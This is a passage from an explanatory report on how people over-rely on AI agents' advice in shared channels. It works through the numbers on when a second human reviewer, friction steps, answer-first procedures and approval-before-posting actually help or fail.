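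In at least two of these datasets, people had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice. If that commitment made them so reluctant to change their minds, a company that requires first answers could replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

The procedure also has a limit that matters more as agents improve. Subtracting a from the formula shows that it beats the AI alone only if

a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))²

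If people are right 70% of the time, the procedure does better than accepting every AI answer only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the procedure would be right 89% of the time, so the team would do better to accept every answer. With experts who are right 90% of the time, the procedure does better until the AI's accuracy reaches almost 99%.

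### When the person and the AI share a mistake

If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, their answers match and the procedure accepts the error without further review. When their errors were independent, this happened on 6 of the 100 questions in the example. It happens more often when both have relied on the same faulty source.

Suppose the AI still gets 20 questions wrong and people still get 30 wrong, but each person now makes the same mistake as the AI on 15 of those 20 questions instead of 6.

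| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Both wrong, accepted unchecked | 6 | 15 |
| Sent to a second person | 38 | 20 |
| Final answers that are right | 82.6 | 78.4 |

The procedure now does worse than the AI alone, at 80. It would also appear to work better, because the person and the AI disagree about half as often. A second person helps little with the remaining disputes in which the AI is wrong, because that person tends to make the same mistake. Something like this may have happened in the real data, where the second person picked the right answer only 47% of the time when the first person had disagreed with a wrong AI.

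A company could limit the problem by having a second person check a random sample of matching answers against a different source. That would at least show how many shared mistakes were going unnoticed.

### What friction costs

The value of a forcing step depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a 30-second delay reduces the share of wrong answers that readers follow by 16 percentage points, as the forcing steps did with the meals. If the agent is wrong a quarter of the time, the delay prevents one followed error for every 25 answers and adds about 12 minutes of waiting. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, preventing one followed error takes about 310 answers and 2.6 hours of waiting. That may still be worthwhile for risky commands, but this calculation leaves out any right answers that the delay leads people to reject.

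Annoyance is harder to measure. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca said participants disliked the forcing steps. The ratings in the 2021 paper suggest the dislike was mild on average. People found the system more complex with a forcing step (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they weren't significantly less keen to use it. But fifteen minutes of paid work may not show how people would feel after a month. The Communications of the ACM article also quotes a prediction that people will abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, while professionals in medicine or law may put up with them.

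People also get used to interruptions and stop reading them, which psychologists call habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a long-running study in which people paid less attention to computer security warnings that were repeated, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. They also cite evidence that people disregard messages more when the messages interrupt another task. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing steps can contribute to "alert fatigue" among doctors, and that some research has found that such steps make people defer to a machine more. Most of the experiments above lasted an hour or less, so they measured friction while it was new.

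Making an AI's advice easier to check may be a better use of effort than making people slower to accept it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise five experiments with 731 people in which an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A command that an engineer can try on a test server with one click meets that condition, but a link to a 40-page document probably doesn't.

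### One reader's friction doesn't stop the others

In all the forcing experiments, the person who had to pause or answer first was the one who would decide. In a channel, that step usually falls on whoever tagged the agent, while everyone else sees the finished answer. In the earlier example of twelve readers who each have a one-in-five chance of acting on a wrong answer, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. If the step halves the risk only for the person who asked, that chance falls to 92%. If it halves the risk for all twelve, the chance falls to 72%. If a check before posting stops half of the wrong answers and readers behave as before, it falls to 47%.

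A chat program can delay an AI agent's post for everyone in the channel, which might also give a colleague time to reply first. But people who open the thread an hour later won't wait at all, so they will read the answer before making their own guess. A timer that starts when each reader opens the message would fix this, but it would cost twelve times as much.

An agent could offer advice on request by posting a collapsed reply that each reader has to open. This restores some of the effort that keeps people from getting advice in private, and it would suit busy channels where most readers don't need the answer. It stops working once somebody quotes the answer in the thread.

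Requiring people to answer first is awkward in a shared channel. If an engineer writes "I think it's 40 hours, what do you get?", the agent may drift towards that guess, and so may everyone else. The engineer would need to record the guess somewhere the agent and other readers couldn't see it until the agent had replied, such as a poll with hidden results. The hybrid confirmation tree similarly loses its main advantage if the second person has already followed the argument in the thread. It also needs questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether a change is safe to release.

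A prompt to find fault with an agent's advice may be more useful in a channel, because other people can read the answer. If the person who asked the agent posts "This assumes we're still on the old database", their colleagues can see the problem too. This benefit is untested, and there is only weak evidence that such prompts help even the person who answers them. If that person copies their answer from the agent, the thread could also look more carefully checked than it is.

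### Approval before an agent posts

Approval is the only one of the five forms that can stop a wrong answer from reaching the other readers. If Meta's agent had needed the engineer's approval before it posted on the forum, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the error.

Approvers have the same weaknesses as other readers of AI advice. They typically see a fluent draft before forming a view, and the person who tagged the agent often did so because they didn't know the answer. None of these experiments tested approval in a channel, but Ghosh and colleagues' participants had a similar task, judging whether an AI's draft was ready to use. Many missed the planted errors, and feedback was less accurate on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones.

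Approval can also make other people less careful. Suppose that without it, colleagues correct 40% of an agent's wrong answers, leaving 60% uncorrected. Now suppose that an approver who clicks through most drafts stops 30% of the wrong answers, and that colleagues, assuming somebody has checked the post, correct only 10% of the rest. Then 63% of the wrong answers are posted and left uncorrected (0.7 × 0.9), slightly more than without approval.

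People who are asked for too many approvals predictably start clicking through them out of habit. If an agent drafts 200 answers a week and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes ten hours. If only the 20 drafts that tell someone to change a system or share data need approval, checking takes one hour, and the approver is less likely to get bored. Some evidence supports saving interruptions for risky moments. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that security researchers found people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when a risky action was briefly blocked.

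For those 20 drafts, a company could have the approver write down their own advice before opening the agent's version. It could also replace the "Approve" button with a text box where the approver writes what they did. Writing "I ran this on the test server, but not with customer data" takes longer than clicking, and it lets other readers know what nobody has checked yet.
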